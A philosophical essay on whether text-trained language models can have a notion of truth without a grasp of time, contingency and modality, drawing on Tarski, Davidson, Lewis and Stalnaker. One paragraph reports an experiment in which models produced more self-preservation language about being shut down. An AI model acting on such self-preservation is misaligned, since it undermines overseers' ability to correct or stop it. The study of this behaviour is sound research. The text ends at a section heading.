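# Whether a language model can have a notion of truth without a grasp of time and possibility

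## Truth conditions, possible worlds and text-trained models

The truth condition of a sentence is how things must be for the sentence to be true. Many philosophers of language consider knowing a sentence's truth condition central to understanding it. Someone who understands "The bridge is open" knows how things must be for it to be true, even if she doesn't know whether the bridge is open. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce such sentences after being trained largely to predict text. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether these models could have a notion of truth, meaning the capacity to treat a sentence as correct or incorrect depending on how things are.

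One argument that a language model cannot have a notion of truth without a grasp of time and possibility starts from truth conditions. A sentence's truth condition is how things must be for the sentence to be true. Such a condition seems to make sense only if things could be otherwise, and whether many sentences are true also depends on the time. A further premise is that text gives a model no grasp of time, possibility or necessity. Judging the argument requires a little semantics, the theory of meaning, and a rough idea of how a language model produces sentences.

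### Tarski's schema

Modern work on truth conditions goes back to the Polish logician Alfred Tarski, who wanted a definition of truth precise enough for use in logic. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, asked under what conditions the sentence "snow is white" is true, and gave an answer that looks almost too simple:

The sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

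The words "snow is white" occur twice in this equivalence. On the left, inside quotation marks, they name a sentence, while on the right they are about snow. The equivalence seems trivial because it uses English to talk about English. Tarski pointed out that one could instead name the sentence by spelling it out, as the three-word sentence whose first word consists of the 19th, 14th, 15th and 23rd letters of the alphabet, and so on. With that description on the left, the equivalence states something a person might not know. A person might also not know that the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. A sentence is true only relative to a language, since the same string of letters can be true in one language and false or meaningless in another.

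Tarski held that a definition of truth is adequate only if it implies every instance of the schema "X is true if, and only if, *p*", where a sentence replaces *p* and a name of that sentence replaces X. He called this test Convention T, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains. Each instance is only a partial definition, which explains what the truth of one sentence consists in. Tarski met the test for formal languages with infinitely many sentences by building the definition up from the parts of sentences. For example, "F and G" holds just when F holds and G holds, and "for all x, G" holds just when G holds whatever object x stands for. He also had to keep the language under study separate from the language of the definition, because a language that can apply "true" to all its own sentences can form "This sentence is not true", which leads to a contradiction.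 The philosopher Donald Davidson later built a theory of meaning on Tarski's work.

The schema does not specify when to assert that snow is white. Tarski insisted on this, and thought that realists, idealists and empiricists could all accept his conception of truth without changing their views about knowledge. A person who can recite an instance of the schema does not necessarily understand its right-hand side.

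The American philosopher David Lewis (1970) made a related point in *General Semantics* against linguists who explained the meaning of a sentence by translating it into a notation of "semantic markers", which he nicknamed "Markerese". Someone can know the Markerese translation of an English sentence without knowing what would make the sentence true. Translation into Latin might serve as well. The method relates symbols to other symbols, and only someone who already understands the second set can connect them to things in the world, such as snow. Lewis was discussing theories of grammar, but a corpus of text also consists of symbols related to one another, so his complaint bears directly on what a model could learn from it.

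### Truth at a world and a time

"Snow is white" is true on almost any day of the year, so it doesn't show that a sentence's truth can change with time, as Tarski's other example, "it is snowing", does. He reported that in one group of people only 15% agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" for them, while 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if, and only if, it is snowing. Yet this sentence is true on some days and false on others, while its meaning stays the same.

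Lewis dealt with such cases by asking what a meaning does. A sentence's meaning determines whether the sentence is true or false in various possible states of affairs, at various times and places, and for various speakers. Since a function determines how one thing depends on others, Lewis defined one for each sentence. It takes a package of circumstances, which he called an index, and returns a truth value. His index had eight entries, including a world, a time, a place and a speaker. David Kaplan (1978) wrote such a package as i = (w, t, p, a, …), where w is the world, t the time, p the position and a the agent. Most of what follows needs only a world and a time, a pair called a point of evaluation.

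A possible world is a complete way things could be. *Varieties of Modality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two examples of how things could have been different: you could have got up later today, or life might never have developed on Earth. Each example describes many possible worlds, which differ in other details. One can use possible worlds to keep track of possibilities without believing that other worlds exist.

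A bridge needs one day of repairs. In the actual world, w1, engineers close it on Tuesday. In another possible world, w2, the crew is free a day earlier and repairs the bridge on Monday, so it is open again by Tuesday.

| "The bridge is open" | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| w1 (repairs on Tuesday) | true | false |
| w2 (repairs on Monday) | false | true |

Each cell is a point of evaluation. The sentence is true at two of them, and one can model the proposition it expresses as the set of those two points, {(w1, Monday), (w2, Tuesday)}. Knowing the truth condition means being able to sort points into those where the sentence is true and those where it is not, including points one has never encountered. It does not require knowing which cell one is in. A traveller who has lost track of the days and heard nothing about repairs still understands the sentence but cannot tell whether it is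 true.

Each column shows the sentence's truth value in different worlds at the same time. On Tuesday the sentence is false in w1 and true in w2, so it is contingent, meaning that it is false as things are but could have been true. The rows show how the truth value changes over time within one world. In w1 the sentence goes from true to false overnight, which is possible because it is tensed, so its truth value depends on when one evaluates it. A necessary sentence is true in every possible world. "Either the bridge is open or it is not" is true in all four cells, but checking two worlds can't establish that a sentence is necessary, because the definition covers every possible world.

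A sentence's truth value can vary between worlds but not between days, or the other way round. "The bridge is open on Monday" is true across the whole w1 row and false across the whole w2 row, so it is contingent but its truth value doesn't change over time. "Today is Tuesday", one of Lewis's examples, is false throughout the Monday column and true throughout the Tuesday column. A system might therefore handle one kind of variation and fail at the other, so anyone who argues that text conveys neither has two separate claims to defend.

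Philosophers disagree about whether times belong in the proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some think only propositions with stable truth values can be the contents of thought and communication. On their view, "The bridge is open" expresses one proposition on Monday, modelled by the set {w1}, and another on Tuesday, modelled by {w2}. Others, especially those who believe that reality itself changes over time, want propositions that can be true today and false tomorrow. Both sides fill in the table the same way but disagree about what to call the proposition.

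Sets of points are also too coarse to be the whole of meaning. As Lewis observed, all tautologies are true at every point, so they share the same set, but it would be absurd to say that they all mean the same thing. A sentence may also have no truth value at some points. On one treatment, "The bridge is open" is neither true nor false in a world where nobody ever built the bridge, and Lewis allowed for functions with gaps of this kind.

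### How a language model learns from text

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. In the main phase of its training it has a single task: given the beginning of a text, assign a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly the units are tokens, which may be words or pieces of words.) Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives simple cases: after "the cat sat on the" comes "mat", and after "what is the capital of France?" comes "Paris". An algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the word that in fact comes next and adjusts the weights so as to make that word a little more probable. It repeats this over a corpus that may run to trillions of words. Multiplying the successive probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage,

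P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

where the upright bar means "given". To generate text, the system picks a next word in line with its probabilities, adds the word to the passage, and starts again.

Suppose a passage begins "Because of repairs, the bridge is". A good model will give "closed" a high probability and "open" a low one. These numbers are estimates of how the text will continue. Neither is a truth value at a world and a time, or the probability that the bridge is closed. If newspapers report closures more often than openings, the estimates will reflect that difference in reporting.

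Asher, Bhar and colleagues (2023), in *Limits for learning with Language Models*, put this contrast in semantic terms. Lewis used functions from indices to truth values; they propose that, for a language model, the meaning of an expression is a function from a context to the longer strings that could continue it. They then build truth conditions from strings. A list such as "a₁ is blue, a₂ is not blue, a₃ is blue" represents a small world. The truth condition of a sentence is the set of lists that describe worlds where it is true, and sentence B follows from sentence A when every list that fits A also fits B. One could use the same method to write a short description of each cell of the bridge table and check whether a model sorts the four correctly. That would fairly test whether the model has the pattern of a truth condition, but it would not answer Lewis's complaint about Markerese, because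 the descriptions are also text.

A language model's training task does not fully describe what the model does. A model trained only to predict text may come to translate between languages or solve mathematical problems. Concluding that a model can have no notion of truth because it only predicts words therefore commits what Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the redescription fallacy. They accept that training data and training task plausibly constrain what a model can learn. An argument from what text lacks is an argument about training data, and to succeed it must show that the trained model lacks the same thing.

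### Which systems the argument is about

Next-word prediction alone produces a base model, which Millière and Buckner describe as good at continuing text plausibly but hardly useful, because it cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. A base model trained only on text, with no images, tools or feedback on its answers, is a text-only model. Developers rarely release such a model as a product. In post-training, they train it further on curated pairs of prompts and responses, and then on human rankings of its answers, which favour helpful and honest ones. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Unlike a text-only model, a post-trained model has therefore had its answers corrected.

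Other systems also take in images, or can use tools such as a search engine or a database. If a user asks whether the bridge is open today, a system with a live connection to the highway authority can look it up. Its answer then depends on the bridge's state that day, through the live connection rather than old text.

The argument from contingency, time and modality concerns text-only models, which most people never use. Commercial systems such as ChatGPT and Claude typically go through alignment, as Schüle notes, and many now have tools or image input, so even a sound argument about text-only models would not by itself settle the question for these systems. How far it extends to them depends on what post-training changes in the model. Schüle holds that alignment controls the output and leaves the internal representations largely as they were, and he cites experiments in which earlier GPT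 models had similar semantic abilities before alignment. Millière and Buckner report a contrary proposal by Mollo and Millière that human rankings select internal states for their contribution to factually accurate answers, and can thereby give those states the function of tracking facts. Similar behaviour before and after alignment does not decide between the two views, because Mollo and Millière's claim is about the standard by which a state counts as correct or mistaken, and that standard could change while the behaviour stayed much the same.

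### Output, internal states and the notion of truth

Disputes about language models and truth often confuse three questions. The first is whether the sentences a model produces have truth conditions. A painted sign that reads "The bridge is open" has a truth condition, though the sign has no mind; in world w1 it is true on Monday and false on Tuesday. Lewis distinguished the study of a language as an abstract system, which pairs symbols with aspects of the world, from the study of the psychological and social facts that make it the language of some population. As an abstract system, English pairs the sentence with its truth condition no matter who or what produces it. Whether a model's output counts as a use of English depends on the psychological and social facts. The sign counts as a use of English because of the people who put it up, and a model's output may or may not get a comparable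 status from the people who wrote its training text.

Whether anything inside the model has truth conditions is a separate question. The candidates are patterns of activation, the numbers the network computes between input and output. For such a pattern to represent a feature, Millière and Buckner require that it carry information about the feature, that the system use this information, and that the pattern be capable of error. They illustrate the method with grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to read singular or plural off the activations. If the probe succeeds, they remove that information and check whether the model gets verbs wrong. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing information about number impaired the model's subject-verb agreement.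 It is harder to show that the pattern can be wrong, because that requires a theory of what the pattern has the function of representing. Grammatical number is also a feature of words, whereas a pattern representing the bridge as open would have to carry information about the bridge itself, affect the model's output, and count as mistaken when the bridge is shut.

A system can produce sentences that are true or false without having inner states that represent what the sentences are about. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up a stored reply to every possible exchange. Its reply to a question about a bridge might well be true or false in English, yet nothing in the lookup would represent the bridge. Millière and Buckner point out that actual language models are not literally such machines, because they produce text that is absent from their training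 data and can memorise only a limited amount.

Whether a model has a notion of truth is a further question. A fuel gauge carries information that a driver relies on, and it can be wrong, but nobody would say it has an idea of being wrong. Fluency with the word "true" is not enough either. On Tarski's account, anyone who asserts "snow is white" must be ready to assert that the sentence "snow is white" is true, but a model could do that by copying a pattern of quotation marks. Tarski also gave harder cases, in which the word cannot simply be dropped, such as "All consequences of true sentences are true" and "The first sentence written by Plato is true". A person who says the second has no sentence to repeat, but she commits herself to things being as Plato's sentence says, whatever it says. A model can pick up these examples from text too, so better evidence would come from what it does when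 a sentence does not match the facts, and whether it treats the sentence as what is wrong.

According to the argument from contingency, time and modality, text-only models lack this last capacity. A defender of these models can reply that their sentences are true or false in English, or that some activation pattern tracks the true ones, but still needs a premise that connects those facts to having a notion of truth.

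## The argument from contingency, time and modality

Written out in steps, the argument against text-only models is short:

1. A system has a truth-conditional notion of truth only if it grasps that a sentence holds in some circumstances and not in others.
2. Those circumstances differ in how things could be, and in time.
3. Grasping such differences requires something that text alone cannot supply.
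4. A text-only model has only text.
5. So a text-only model has no truth-conditional notion of truth.

In the bridge table, telling Monday from Tuesday in w1 requires a grasp of time, and telling w1 from w2 on the same Tuesday requires a grasp of contingency. Modality covers more than contingency, since it includes what must be so and what would have happened. Someone who fully grasped possibility and necessity would also grasp contingency, because a contingent sentence is one that is neither necessary nor impossible. But someone can grasp contingency without grasping the rest of modality. For example, a child may know that the bridge might have been open and still be very bad at working out what would have followed if the crew had gone on strike.

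Premise 4 is more than a definition, because it depends on the unstated assumption that nothing in the model makes up for what the text leaves out. Text is the model's only training input, but its architecture and learning algorithm might also contribute something that the text lacks. Nativists about language make a similar claim about children. Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, hold that a child builds a grammar from "minuscule data" with the help of a genetically installed "operating system". They deny that language models have anything comparable because, they say, these programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as possible ones. The argument needs the assumption whether or not they are right.

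### A reconstruction and its sources

The numbered version of the argument is a reconstruction. No published source appears to give it in this form, or to name contingency, time and modality together as the three things that text leaves out. Its parts come from writers with different aims, several of whom make weaker claims than the argument needs.

Miller's *ChatGPT Doesn't Know Anything* reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning contingency, time or modality. Miller argues that knowing something requires believing it, and that believing it means accepting a proposition, not just stating it. In his view, ChatGPT has no attitude towards what it produces, so it knows nothing. He would rather call it an enormous text that readers explore by typing. He thinks it clear that ChatGPT has no beliefs, and offers little argument for this. The lack of any grasp of contingency, time and modality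 could supply the missing argument, since it is hard to see how a system could accept a proposition if it had no idea of what it would be for the proposition to be false.

Van Roy (2023), in *ChatGPT and the concept of 'truth'*, argues that the technology behind ChatGPT contains no notion of truth, and that a language model would have to build a model of the world during training to acquire one. Giannakidou and Mari (2024), in *The Human and the Mechanical*, give a fuller defence based on what people do when they assert something. A speaker who says "It is raining" has judged the sentence true, and a listener can check it by looking outside. A speaker who says "John must be at home" uses "must" to show what kind of judgement she has made. Such judgements rest on evidence about reality and on the speaker's own preferences and private beliefs. Giannakidou and Mari argue that language models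 have neither this evidence nor such preferences and beliefs, and therefore cannot believe, know or even lie. Their argument needs a step from lacking evidence to lacking the concept of truth, but the traveller in the bridge example lacks the evidence and still understands the sentence.

The blog essay *Language Models and Meaning* illustrates contingency with two sentences about scalpels. "A scalpel is a surgical instrument" is true because of what the words mean, while "A scalpel is sharp" depends on the facts. A model trained on text assigns both sentences a high probability and, according to the essay, cannot tell which kind of truth each one is. But a model might be able to learn the difference, since people often write about blunt scalpels and hardly ever about scalpels that aren't instruments.

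A more formal treatment comes from Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*. He takes the meaning of a sentence to be the set of states of the world in which it is true, a view he attributes to Davidson, and asks whether training gives a model any information about which states obtain. Let C be the training corpus, P the prompt, x a possible output, and V_s a function that marks each state of the world as obtaining or not in situation s. The training process never observes V_s, so the trained model f̂ satisfies

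f̂(x | C, P, V_s) = f̂(x | C, P) for every s.

The most probable output may therefore be false. If the newspapers and the prompt stay the same, the model writes the same sentence about the bridge whether the bridge is open or closed.

This proves that a model's output carries no guarantee of truth, which is less than premise 3 requires. The equation holds the corpus fixed while the facts vary, though different facts would usually have led journalists to write different reports. A human reader with the same newspapers would also believe the same thing in both cases, yet nobody would conclude that she lacks a notion of truth. Bouyamourn himself finds a use for text. One of his remedies is a model that learns from sensors, but another checks each output against a body of verified written statements and discards any output that does not paraphrase one of them.

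*Language Models Understand Us, Poorly* (2022) is an early source for the part of the argument about time. It predicts that models with "no notion of time" will do badly on tests of temporal bias. It also states that models may be able to learn meaning, and that the problem is only that their input under-specifies human meanings.

The best-known statement about modality comes from Chomsky and his co-authors, who hold that the deepest flaw of these programs is that they cannot say "what is not the case and what could and could not be the case". In their example, "The apple falls" is a description and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction, and a program can produce either correctly. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity, which requires thinking about how things might have gone. Chomsky and his co-authors accept that models can make statements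 about the past and the future, so their argument does not support the part about time.

Saba (2023), in *Towards Explainable and Language-Agnostic LLMs*, approaches modality through semantics. The extension of a name or description is the thing it picks out, and its intension is, roughly, the way it picks that thing out. "Aristotle" and "the tutor of Alexander the Great" have the same extension. Saba reports that GPT-4 swapped one for the other in a sentence beginning with "perhaps", which produced the absurd suggestion that Alexander's tutor might not have been Alexander's tutor. He infers that neural networks of this kind are "purely extensional" and bound to fail in such contexts. He thinks language models have mastered quite a bit of semantics, and he attributes the failure to their architecture, whereas according to premise 3 the text is the cause.

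The result that looks most like a proof of premise 3 comes from Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They imagined a learner that can check, any number of times, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Programmers write such checks into their code, and true sentences in ordinary text might play a similar role. If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic, the learner can group equivalent expressions together. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and files each expression under the first string with the same value.

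The method breaks down for some languages in which an expression's value depends on its context. Merrill and his co-authors describe a family of Python-based languages that differ in the value of a constant M, which may be infinite. The only evidence about M comes from programs that test whether some number n is smaller than it. A learner that has tried every n up to a million, and found each one smaller, still cannot tell an infinite M from an M of a billion, and no finite number of tests can show that M is infinite. The parallel with "The bridge is open" is limited, because the value of that sentence changes with circumstances in the world, while a value in the proof depends only on the surrounding text. Merrill and colleagues make no strong claims about natural language, although they expect it to be harder than code. A learner that fails to recover every value may also still grasp that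 values vary.

### Ackermann and Emanuilov on flat semantic space

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) come closest to working out this argument in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They try to explain hallucination, the production of fluent falsehoods, by drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger held that people first encounter a hammer as something for building with, inside a network of practices and purposes, rather than as a handle with a head attached. He called this network of significance the world.

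Ackermann and Emanuilov see a resemblance to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Its central operation is self-attention. Each token enters as a list of numbers, from which the network computes three more lists, called a query, a key and a value. The network compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens. The closer the match, the more of the other token's value it mixes into an updated list for the first token. It repeats this many times in parallel and across many layers, so each token's list comes to reflect its relations to the other tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov think models are so fluent because human writing is shaped by the human world and self-attention picks up the relations in it.

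Ackermann and Emanuilov call the resulting space "flat" because tokens relate only to other tokens. In their account, human understanding has further structures. People understand things against a past, present and future (temporality), their feelings shape how a situation strikes them (mood), and they are already living a life in which they are concerned with how things turn out (care). These structures "curve" the space by ruling out some continuations in advance, such as a story in which Aristotle learned from Galileo. In a flat space, any continuation that fits statistically remains available. Ackermann and Emanuilov add that models have no structure for projecting alternative possibilities and can only repeat patterns in what people have written about causes.

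Ackermann and Emanuilov's account therefore includes both time and modality. It doesn't treat contingency separately, and it includes mood and care, which have no counterpart in the numbered argument. Kim and Jo, in *AI is incapable of telling the truth*, go further in that direction, arguing that human beings can speak truthfully because their mortal existence is at stake when they speak. A bigger difference from the numbered argument is that Ackermann and Emanuilov locate the fault in the transformer and the way developers train it. If they are right, adding pictures to the training data would not obviously help, whereas premise 3 leaves open that it might.

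They also describe transformers as "coherence engines". A model must always produce another token, its training rewards resemblance to human writing, and fine-tuning rewards complete answers over refusals. They argue that the model therefore can't suspend judgment or decline to answer, and produces something plausible instead. But a model can continue with "I don't know", so having to produce another token doesn't force it to assert anything. Developers could also alter what fine-tuning rewards without changing the architecture.

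Ackermann and Emanuilov base their argument partly on seven exchanges with GPT-4, one for each of seven structures taken from Heidegger. Some contain plain errors. After reading that the flashlight is in the drawer and the batteries are on the shelf, the model placed the flashlight on the shelf. It also described Marie Curie discovering nuclear fission in 1950, sixteen years after her death. Other examples are weaker. To illustrate missing temporality, they use one in which a man finishes his coffee, puts on his coat, picks up the vacuum cleaner and goes to the opera. These events are odd, but their order is possible. In another, John meets Sarah at the station and gives her an assignment she had asked for. They count this as a social failure, though the account might well be true.

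Ackermann and Emanuilov also tested twelve models with statements about being shut down, running ten trials per model in each of three conditions. When a fictional history of reasoning preceded the statement, ten of the twelve produced more language of self-preservation, and a reminder that the model has no self or goals reduced it in most. They read this as coherence pressure. A system with an excellent grasp of time and possibility might respond to the framing in the same way, so the experiment doesn't bear on the argument about truth.

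### Whether the claim can be tested

Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that current frontier models are less likely to make the mistake about Aristotle. They attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning and to retrieval, in which a system looks up documents before answering. They regard both as filters over a space that remains flat. That description fits retrieval fairly well but fits reinforcement learning badly, because reinforcement learning changes the network's weights.

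Defenders of the claim also reply that correct answers do not undermine it, because language contains traces of temporality and causality that a model can reproduce. On this view, the same mechanism produces both correct and incorrect answers, so no correct answer could count against the claim.

Ackermann and Emanuilov predict that failures will cluster where a good continuation depends on temporality, mood, the practical use of objects and similar structures, and they call this prediction falsifiable. Ideally, researchers would look for the pattern in base models, without retrieval or reinforcement learning. This could test the prediction if it included a comparison. The prediction about time would fail if, say, a base model made no more mistakes about the order of historical events than about equally difficult questions that don't involve order. They have not run such a test. Their examples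 come from GPT-4, a post-trained model, and include no control questions. Their categories are also so broad that almost any false statement would fit one of them. "Disclosure", for example, covers invented facts in general.

Even if the prediction failed, a defender of the deeper claim could say that the base model had absorbed the traces of time unusually well. The claim would then be a philosophical thesis about what grasping time consists in. One could still defend it by argument, but not by citing the errors of language models, because if a model's successes are not evidence about its grasp of time, neither are its failures. *Critique of some recent philosophy of LLMs' minds*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that people also make mistakes with capacities they have, and concludes that counting mistakes in model output is a methodological dead end. That conclusion goes too far,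 because a systematic pattern of mistakes is evidence of something, though a handful of odd sentences is not enough.

### Three meanings of "lacks"

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "lacks". Suppose a text-only model reads that engineers closed a bridge on Tuesday and then writes that cars crossed it on Tuesday afternoon. One might say three different things about this case.

The model may never represent the difference between Monday and Tuesday, or between the bridge being open and being closed. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) takes a similar view of propositions, saying that current models do not represent them as things that can be true or false.

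The model may represent the difference without grounding. In that case, its internal states would sort the four cells of the table correctly, but nothing would connect those states to a real bridge or to actual days. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) makes a similar point by comparing language to a codebook. A model trained on text can learn which entries are similar and how they combine, but it would need perception to get their content.

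Alternatively, the model may represent the difference but not use it. For example, when asked directly, it outputs that the bridge was closed on Tuesday, but it still sends cars across.

Ackermann and Emanuilov use the word in all three ways. They write that chronological distinctions are "not structurally encoded", which suggests that the model never represents them. They also say that it works with traces of temporality in language, which suggests representation without grounding. Finally, they observe that a model which confuses Aristotle's and Galileo's times often gives the correct dates when asked, so it has the information but fails to use it. This last observation counts against the claim that the model never represents chronology.

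The numbered argument is valid as it stands if "lacks" means "never represents". A system that represents no difference between circumstances cannot grasp that a sentence holds in some and not in others, so the conclusion follows. But this reading makes premise 3 very strong. If even one model clearly learned from text alone to represent temporal order, or the difference between actual and merely possible events, the premise would be false for that difference.

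If the model represents circumstances without grounding, premise 3 is easier to believe but premise 1 is harder. Premise 1 must then mean that a notion of truth requires a grasp tied to real times and real possibilities, which needs a separate defence. Otherwise the argument equivocates, because "grasp" means having the right structure in premise 1 and having it connected to the world in premise 3. Giannakidou and Mari would accept the stronger premise, since they hold that the concept of truth requires the world.

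If the model represents the differences but fails to use them, premise 3 is false and the argument fails, because text has supplied the representation. One can conclude at most that the model is unreliable. Trying to rescue the argument by supposing that the information never affects anything the model does amounts to claiming that the model never represents the differences, because on the criterion that Millière and Buckner apply, a state that the system never uses does not represent anything.

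### Where rival positions part from the argument

Most critics of the argument reject premise 3. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) does so most directly, maintaining that "learning from language is learning about our world" because people use language to store their experience and knowledge. If that is right, the traces that Ackermann and Emanuilov mention may be enough to learn from. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) rejects the version of premise 3 that concerns grounding and argues that internal states of a model trained on text alone can be about things outside language.

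Two other replies concern the text that models produce. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, uses externalist theories, on which a name's reference depends on more than what is in the speaker's head, to argue that proper names in model output refer. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that even a new sentence from a model may inherit its meaning from human writing, though they also raise a separate problem for the view that models only transmit what people have written. Either reply would help to show that a model's sentence about the bridge is true or false. A defender of the argument can accept both, because neither shows that the model, unlike the painted sign, grasps the difference between truth and falsity.

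Some writers accept the conclusion without relying on premise 3. According to *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, what an expression means on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions, and language models have none. The paper treats propositions as sets of possible worlds but adds that its argument does not depend on this choice. On this view, a model that handled worlds and times perfectly would still produce meaningless output.

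Apart from its hidden assumption about the learner, premise 4 is true of text-only models by definition, and the dispute is over how many systems it covers. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, classifies positions partly by whether they attribute semantics to language models, to chatbots trained on feedback, or to both. His four yes-or-no distinctions allow sixteen combinations, and he finds that people have defended only five. Under this scheme, someone could accept the whole argument about text-only models and deny that it applies to chatbots.

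Søgaard also separates referential semantics, which links words to things, from inferential semantics, in which meaning depends on which sentences follow from which. A philosopher who thinks understanding requires only inferential semantics can reject premise 1. On her view, if a model can go from "The bridge is closed today" to "No cars can cross today" and infers nothing about tomorrow, it understands the first sentence, even if it has no grasp of possible worlds.

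## Whether truth conditions require possible worlds and times

According to premise 1, a system has a truth-conditional notion of truth only if it grasps that a sentence is true in some circumstances and not in others. In the bridge example, those circumstances were pairs of a world and a time. Tarski's schema contains no reference to worlds or times, and Donald Davidson built an influential theory of meaning on little more than that schema.

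### Davidson's theory of truth

Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, wanted to explain how people who have learned a finite number of words can understand an unlimited number of sentences. Earlier philosophers had assigned each word an entity as its meaning. Davidson thought these entities were unnecessary, and he used the phrase "the father of Annette" to show why. Even if "the father of" stands for some abstract entity, we still need a rule to work out whom the whole phrase refers to. The rule is that "the father of" followed by a name refers to the father of whoever bears that name. With a small extension, this rule also covers "the father of the father of Annette" and every longer phrase of this kind, without mentioning the abstract entity.

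Davidson wanted a theory that would give the meaning of every sentence in a language. Its results could have taken the form "*s* means that *p*", but he expected the logic of "means that" to be as hard to explain as meaning itself. He instead used Tarski's schema, "*s* is true if and only if *p*". Such a theory has a clause for each basic word and construction, and together the clauses imply a truth condition for every sentence. Davidson held that giving a sentence's truth condition is a way of giving its meaning.

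Davidson's theory of truth contains no possible worlds, and its "if and only if" requires only that the two sides are both true or both false. The theory does contain times, since "I am tired", spoken by person *p* at time *t*, is true if and only if *p* is tired at *t*. Davidson therefore treated truth as a relation between a sentence, a person and a time, and he pointed out that even "Socrates is wise" depends on the time because of its tense. He did nothing similar for possibility, and he listed counterfactual sentences among those whose logical form was still unknown.

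### Snow and grass

Since snow is white and grass is green, the following is true as well:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green.

Someone who learned English from a theory with this result would know something true about the sentence but not what it means. Davidson discussed the example and replied that one cannot judge such a result in isolation, because the theory must derive it from clauses that also give correct results for every other sentence.

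Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, explains why this requirement seemed to be enough. People point at things and say "That is white" or "That is snow". A theory that reached the odd result by matching "white" with green things would also imply that someone who points at a snowdrift and says "That is white" speaks truly only if the snowdrift is green. One can catch this mistake by considering only actual objects, speakers and times. If one could catch every mistake this way, Davidson would have had a theory of meaning without modality.

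In 1976 John Foster and Brian Loar showed that truth conditions do not require possible worlds and times. For example, suppose a clause gives the condition under which the French verb "dort" ("is sleeping") is true of someone. If we add a further condition that always holds, such as that the earth moves, the clause will still be correct for every person at every time.

| Condition proposed for "Marie dort" | Right in every actual case | Right if things had been different | Gives the meaning |
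|---|---|---|---|
| Marie is sleeping | yes | yes | yes |
| Marie is sleeping and the earth moves | yes | no | no |
| Marie is sleeping and 2 + 2 = 4 | yes | yes | no |

Davidson's later reply rules out the condition about the earth. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, he required the biconditionals to be laws of an empirical theory, and laws support counterfactuals. For example, a law about falling objects implies that a rock would have fallen at a certain rate if someone had dropped it. Likewise, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" would be true if and only if snow were white, even in a world where snow has some other colour. The biconditional about grass fails this test, because if snow had been black and grass still green, the German sentence would have been false. The condition about the earth also fails, because "Marie dort" would still have been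 true if the earth had stood still while Marie slept.

Counterfactuals cannot show that the condition about 2 + 2 is unwanted, because it would hold whatever else had happened. Ludwig concludes that a lawlike theory of truth may still fail to give meanings. Pietroski argues in *Fostering Liars* that for any standard of lawlikeness Davidson's defenders propose, a critic can construct an unwanted biconditional that meets it.

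Many critics also thought that Davidson had made a fatal concession by appealing to counterfactuals at all. They thought he had promised an extensional account of what a person knows when she understands a language, one that uses only what words refer to and which sentences are true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson denied having promised this. He held that only the theory itself had to be extensional, and that what an interpreter knows about the theory, such as that its results are laws, could involve modal notions.

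The interpreter still needs modality to justify choosing one theory over another, because she has to ask what would have made the speaker's sentence true if snow had been black. It does not follow that the speaker has to ask this. Ludwig notes that Davidson did not suppose that even interpreters know such a theory, which was meant to describe their ability. Certain counterfactuals must be true of a competent speaker, such as that she would have stopped calling snow white if it had turned black before her eyes. But counterfactuals are also true of things that have no idea of possibility, such as a lump of sugar that would have dissolved if it had been put in water.

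Davidson's concession therefore supports only a weak version of premise 1, that a speaker's use of a sentence must depend on the facts in a way that would carry over to other circumstances. The stronger version, that the speaker must grasp that there are other circumstances, needs a separate argument.

### Lewis and Stalnaker on content

Davidson added possibilities later to repair his theory, but the American philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker made them basic. On their approach, the content of a belief or statement is a division of possibilities into those that fit it and those that don't. Stalnaker explained this by saying that to believe the bridge is open is to rule out the possibilities in which it is closed, and to assert that it is open is to propose that everyone in the conversation rule them out too. On this view, an assertion that ruled out nothing would give nobody any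 information.

This approach avoids the snow and grass problem because some possible worlds have black snow and green grass, so the two sentences are true in different sets of worlds. But the condition about 2 + 2 remains a problem, because adding it to "Marie is sleeping" doesn't change the set of worlds in which the sentence is true. Lewis avoided this problem by building a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts, so that two sentences could be true in the same worlds and still differ in meaning.

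If Lewis and Stalnaker are right, a system that does not distinguish between possibilities has no contents, so it has nothing to evaluate as true or false. That strongly supports a version of premise 1, though this version may be weaker than the argument against text-only models needs. On Stalnaker's account, an animal without language can have beliefs because its inner states vary with its surroundings and guide what it does. A dog that expects its owner at the door is in a state that fits some possibilities and not others, but it need not have thought about how things might have been. So even if content divides possibilities, it remains an open question whether a notion of truth requires the thinker to know that it does.

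### Deflationism

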